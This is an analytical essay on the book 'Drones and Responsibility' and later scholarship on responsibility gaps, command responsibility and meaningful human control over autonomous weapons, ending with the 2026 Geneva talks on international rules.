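A court needs more than a moral argument to hold a commander responsible. In his 2016 dissertation, which covers the same question as his chapter in the book, Saxon finds some cases easy. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded city, knowing it cannot reliably spare civilians, commits a war crime. A superior who learns that a junior officer is misusing such weapons must stop the attacks, if necessary by switching the weapons off, and may be liable for failing to. Command responsibility applies to the superior because the subordinate is the junior officer, not the machine.

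Responsibility is hardest to assign when a commander carefully chooses the weapon, target and settings, but the weapon attacks civilians anyway. The commander has no criminal intent and so commits no crime. The lawyer Geoffrey Corn proposes prosecuting the officer who approved the weapon for service. Saxon would allow this if the officer knowingly or recklessly approved a flawed system. He opposes prosecution in other cases because it would punish officers who were not at fault and threaten the presumption of innocence. Saxon accepts a limited gap in responsibility in order to treat defendants fairly.

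Saxon points out that such outcomes already occur without autonomous weapons. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, on a fuel tanker that the Taliban had stolen. The strike allegedly killed more than a hundred civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case because Klein had not known that civilians were there. The case supports Saxon's claim that the gap is not new, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who finds the prosecutors' decision unsatisfactory.

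Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs that attack, even if the system fails and hits the wrong target, just as a gunner does when an ordinary missile goes astray. The difficulty is proving the required state of mind, for which courts have set different standards. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have required intent only for the attack itself and accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. The rules of the International Criminal Court require intent and knowledge for both the attack and the victims' civilian status. A commander who recklessly trusted an unreliable weapon might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not the Court's.

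Programmers are even harder to convict of war crimes, because they usually work in peacetime and their work isn't connected to a particular conflict. But states remain responsible for what their forces do. Gaeta rejects a suggestion by the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin that full autonomy might remove this responsibility. States have also paid for acts that nobody ordered. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American sergeant who left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians. The United States compensated those affected.

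Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes a new crime, the negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would cover people and organisations responsible for designing, deploying or controlling fully autonomous weapons, if their negligence caused unlawful harm or created a substantial risk of it. Vuletić wants states to harmonise their national laws on this. The proposal would cover much of the conduct that war crimes requiring intent miss, and a national offence need not require the programmer's work to be connected with a war. It is consistent with Saxon's objection to punishment without fault, because negligence is a fault. It would still leave the accidents Müller describes unpunished, which is right if everyone took due care.

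### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose to close the moral gap by having designers, developers and commanders voluntarily accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including things nobody could predict. They call this a "moral gambit". Chomanski explains in *A Moral Bind?* (2023) that the proposal includes safeguards such as regular ethical audits and a process for identifying mistakes and providing redress. Taddeo and Blanchard restrict it to non-lethal weapons, so it would not permit an army to use the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

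Chomanski doubts that armed forces would hold anyone to such a promise. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody, even though humans had carried out the strike and it received worldwide attention. An unpredictable malfunction that only damaged property would attract far less attention. Chomanski also cites an Amnesty International report on the American military justice system, in which commanders decide whether cases go to trial and may have their own conduct to protect.

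If the promise did have consequences, Chomanski fears the opposite result, that commanders might leave an autonomous weapon unused when it could have saved lives. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration similarly face blame for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, one of them agreed that synthetic human insulin was safe and effective but refused to approve it after only four months because of how that would look if anything went wrong. This second worry seems weaker, because some excess caution is easier to accept with a weapon whose errors kill bystanders than with insulin.

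A more basic problem is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person deserve it. Whether a commander is blameworthy depends on whether the risk they took was reasonable, not on whether they volunteered to take the blame. But a promise to take the blame can create other obligations, such as a duty to explain what happened and help put it right.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio, one of the book's editors, and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility. Culpability is deserved blame, moral accountability is the ability to explain one's actions to others, public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to citizens, and active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal could strengthen all of these except culpability. Sparrow's argument is mainly about culpability, and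 it does not excuse engineers and commanders from the duty to prevent harm.

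## Keeping humans in control through delegation and design

Engineers and commanders can prevent harm only if they can see what a weapon is doing, and why, in time to intervene. The design chapters of *Drones and Responsibility*, by Tjerk de Greef, by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Michael Nagenborg, and by Asa Kasher, discuss how to build drones that make this possible.

### The machine as a junior colleague

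According to the abstract of de Greef's chapter, people must supervise intelligent systems, including future drones, to avoid a responsibility gap. De Greef treats such a system like a junior team member. It can help at various stages of a decision, with varying degrees of freedom, but a human remains in charge. Someone who delegates a task to a junior colleague is still responsible for choosing a suitable task and checking the result.

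The abstract connects this with command responsibility. The legal doctrine fits machines poorly, but a commander's moral duty to supervise subordinates applies even when the subordinate is a machine.

*Design for responsibility* (de Greef and Leveringhaus, 2015), a separate article by two of the book's contributors, describes this kind of supervision in more detail. Its central idea is moral perception, meaning knowledge of the morally relevant facts of a situation, such as whether the people in a truck are armed. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers have been unable to escape blame just by citing their orders. De Greef and Leveringhaus argue that soldiers must show that they could not have known the facts that made the order wrong. If a drone operator's display leaves out the children in the truck, the operator has a good excuse, and a designer's choice has made it harder to hold anyone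 responsible. Engineers therefore have a duty not to distort or needlessly restrict what operators can perceive.

Distance can improve or impair moral perception. An operator who is in no danger may judge more accurately than frightened soldiers like the Americans at My Lai in Vietnam, who took villagers for guerrillas and massacred them. But too little stress makes people less alert. Drones also carry so many sensors and stay in the air for so long that a single operator may be unable to process everything they collect. A machine can filter the information, but it may discard an important detail.

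Engineers have long tried to decide which tasks to hand over to machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished ten levels of automation. A later model divided each task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed a different level for each, so that a machine might analyse radar signals by itself but never choose a target. De Greef helped develop a model in which the level can also vary from one object to the next. Under a "working agreement", a naval officer might let the machine identify clear-cut radar contacts and personally identify the ambiguous ones.

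De Greef and Leveringhaus combine these agreements with what they call a partnership architecture, in which the human and the machine assess the situation separately and at the same time. The machine assesses an object even when the human is already dealing with it, so that their conclusions can be compared. If an officer has classified a boat as hostile and the machine has classified it as a fishing vessel, the disagreement gives the officer a reason to look again. This is better than the arrangement in Taranis, where the human judges a target that the machine has already found and classified, because an independent view makes errors easier to notice.

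Eight navy officers tried the design in an earlier study. They liked the division of labour, especially when they had to decide under pressure. This is weak evidence for the design, because it concerns the officers' opinions and not whether they made fewer mistakes. Some officers said they accepted the machine's interpretation without fully agreeing with it. That could be reasonable trust in the machine, or the deference that the design ought to prevent.

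### What a person can decide in 100 seconds

The article's best example is an attack on a modern frigate. Its radar detects an anti-ship missile near the horizon, roughly 30 kilometres away, flying at about 300 metres per second. The time to impact is

30,000 m ÷ 300 m/s = 100 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because their defences must work before the missile arrives. They begin with electronic countermeasures and decoys, then fire short-range missiles, and use a gun such as Phalanx if everything else fails. De Greef and Leveringhaus report that navies accept full autonomy only for this last resort. If the gun opens fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, five seconds remain before impact. A missile flying three times as fast would leave only 33 seconds from detection to impact.

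In 100 seconds a trained officer can check that the contact is behaving like a missile, compare it with the known positions of friendly aircraft, and approve or veto a response, but has little time to find out anything new. Whether the decision is meaningful therefore depends mostly on what the officer knew before the alarm, such as which aircraft to expect and how often the radar is wrong. Having more time does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had about seven minutes to identify an approaching aircraft. They mistook an airliner with 290 people on board for an Iranian fighter and shot it down.

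With the gun, the important decisions come earlier still, before the commander switches it to "weapons free". A commander who does this far out at sea knows fairly well what the gun will shoot at, but the same order could be reckless near a busy airport. Requiring a sailor to approve each burst in the last five seconds would add hardly any human judgement.

### Designing for values and testing the result

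Van Wynsberghe and Nagenborg's chapter, "Civilizing Drones by Design", discusses value-sensitive design. Researchers who use this approach usually identify the people a technology affects and the values at stake, study how people use and experience it, and translate the values into technical requirements. Findings at one stage may lead them to revise another. To protect civilians, for example, engineers might require a drone to abort an attack if its camera loses sight of the target.

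Van Wynsberghe later applied similar ideas outside the military. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe (2020), in *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones*, treat the use of drones in public healthcare as a social experiment that needs ethical guidelines to protect the people it affects. Weapons are a harder case because a hospital can consult people living under a flight path, but an army will not invite enemy civilians to help design its drones, even though those civilians have the most to lose. Someone else has to represent their interests, and armies may be tempted to leave that to their own engineers.

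The approach has nonetheless reached military research. Verdiesen's Delft dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), supported by the Dutch army, uses the same three kinds of work. Verdiesen interviewed experts, ran a structured deliberation about values, and simulated how staff might plan a drone's mission and evaluate it after the flight.

Kasher's chapter is called "The Threshold of Killing Drones: The Modular Turing Imitation Game". The word "modular" suggests separate tests for separate abilities, such as recognising a surrender or judging whether an attack is proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) had already described an "ethical Turing Test", which a robot would pass if nobody could distinguish it from a morally ideal human soldier. That is a far higher standard than matching the average soldier, who is sometimes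 frightened or vengeful.

Any test of this kind shows only how a machine behaves in the situations the examiners thought of. Passing the test also doesn't make the machine answerable for what it does, so an army would still need to decide who is responsible for using it.

### Tracking and tracing

In summarising their book, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio wrote of avoiding "responsibility gaps" but did not mention "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats already knew. Verdiesen notes that the British organisation Article 36 gets the credit for putting it at the centre of the debate, in papers published from 2013 onwards. But diplomats had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

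Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process behind the decision can respond to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to run into the street and help an injured person, yet be unable to do it because the phobia keeps the decision from responding to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to a group of people and the machines they act through, and derive two conditions.

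The first is tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. To explain what it means to respond to facts, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would believe if things were different. Suppose that a commander must not attack if children are near the target. Then:

- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
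- If no children were present, the system would not register any.

The system must also hold fire when the children appear. No sensor is perfect, so somebody has to decide how reliable the sensors must be.

These conditions exclude some systems that do very well in tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to work, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon with the same flaw could pass an imitation game held on one training ground and then kill the wrong people in a different landscape.

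The second condition is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where we trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink. The case of the driver with epilepsy is similar.

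The same person must understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training and overestimates what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but nobody understands enough to prevent an accident. Good records would not help, because tracing requires someone to have the right understanding before anything goes wrong.

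The two conditions also explain why an operator who presses a button whenever a light goes on is not in control. The example comes from the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The operator causes the weapon to fire but cannot tell from the light who is at the target, and so would press the button whether it was a tank or a school bus. The operator also doesn't know what makes the light go on. If it came on only for lawful targets, the credit would belong to whoever designed the system and decided where to use it.

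So a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. More controversially, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think one is always necessary. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda had replied that NATO's procedures for planning attacks could provide enough control without this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier and from far away, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow them without understanding the machine. They thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks unsupervised in complicated surroundings. But some defensive weapons, such as a ship's gun far out at sea, might be both fully autonomous and under meaningful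 human control.

### Disagreements about the theory

Under this theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this unpleasant result, and say that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. This seems right, since such a commander is plainly to blame. But a rule requiring meaningful human control could not then replace the rules that protect civilians.

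Miller (2025) finds the word "meaningful" ambiguous when applied to control. It might mean only that the control is effective, or also that a morally responsible person exercises it and acts rightly. Miller also argues that control comes in degrees. A weapon that learns is less predictable, which reduces control without necessarily ending it. How much this matters depends on whether the weapon can go on learning during a mission, how much explosive it carries, how far it can travel and whether civilians are nearby. It matters much less for a small drone over trenches that civilians left long ago than for the same drone over a city. Weighing these factors helps a commander more than asking whether control is present or absent.

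Tracking faces a deeper difficulty. Miller argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence and can only follow physical stand-ins for them. A programmer might tell a robot to fire only at two-legged figures who carry weapons, wear a certain shade of uniform and are not close to other figures. Miller doubts that any such stand-in will reliably match the moral property. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they never required machines to understand morality, only to respond well enough in the setting where people use them. This reply works at sea and perhaps in trenches. In a town, where a fighter may wear ordinary clothes and a shepherd may carry a rifle, the stand-ins do not reliably separate fighters from civilians.

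Miller would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but might permit some that a human supervises and can stop. Miller also prefers to speak of collective responsibility, shared by the politicians, commanders, designers and operators who knew or should have known the risks. That would let us blame both the programmers and the commander in the 2018 example, if each ought to have asked the other more questions. But each might assume the others are dealing with the problem. Tracing is a better guide for an army setting up a project, because it requires finding a particular person who understands the whole system.

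Verdiesen gives three reasons why meaningful human control is not enough. First, different fields understand control differently. Second, engineers and soldiers usually mean the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once an autonomous weapon is on its way. Third, the specialist literature has not produced a consistent, usable concept. Verdiesen therefore proposes adding human oversight, which also covers the institutions that authorise missions and review them afterwards.

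The second reason is weak against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who explicitly reject direct control as the standard, and some autonomous weapons can be recalled anyway. The third is stronger, because "relevant" reasons and "sufficient" responsiveness leave much to the judgement of whoever applies the theory. Two governments could both endorse it and still disagree about every actual weapon. Oversight would not settle such disagreements either, but it would establish who has to consider them and when.

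### The book's influence

The 2018 article is the best evidence that the book influenced later work, and Santoni de Sio worked on both. The article cites the book's introduction and three chapters, drawing most heavily on Saxon's. That chapter lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place, whether staff can switch it off at once and whether the enemy could take it over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the list to argue that commanders may be unable to understand such weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. They also cite Saxon on how people who rely on computers tend to feel less responsible.

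Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw little on the other contributors. They cite Leveringhaus's chapter for the suggestion that programmers should be aware of their moral responsibility, and mention Kasher's in a footnote about keeping autonomous weapons to suitable operations. They took a problem and some of their evidence from the book, but their theory comes from Fischer, Ravizza and Nozick. They list *Drones and Responsibility* among works that discuss whether people remain responsible for robots but have not yet used what philosophers know about control.

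Citation figures also suggest a modest direct influence. Scopus lists 11 citations for the introduction by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, though it covers books less thoroughly than journals. Verdiesen describes work by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that builds on the 2018 article by turning tracking and tracing into practical properties for designers. Miller also cites the article.

The book is much harder to connect with diplomacy. According to ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted the principle in August 2018 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. The book's main concern is similar, but campaigners and UN officials had voiced it before the book appeared, and no UN, Red Cross or government paper is known to rely on the book. The closest link is through Verdiesen, who attended the expert group as a member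 of the Dutch delegation, and Santoni de Sio, who was one of the dissertation's two supervisors. The book's ideas may have reached the negotiations this way, but the link does not show that they had any effect.

### The negotiations in Geneva

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that international agreement went no further than this principle. Even governments and scholars who wanted to require meaningful human control disagreed about what it demanded. Requiring a human to approve every attack would rule out the way navies use Phalanx, while requiring proper planning procedures might allow almost anything.

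On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
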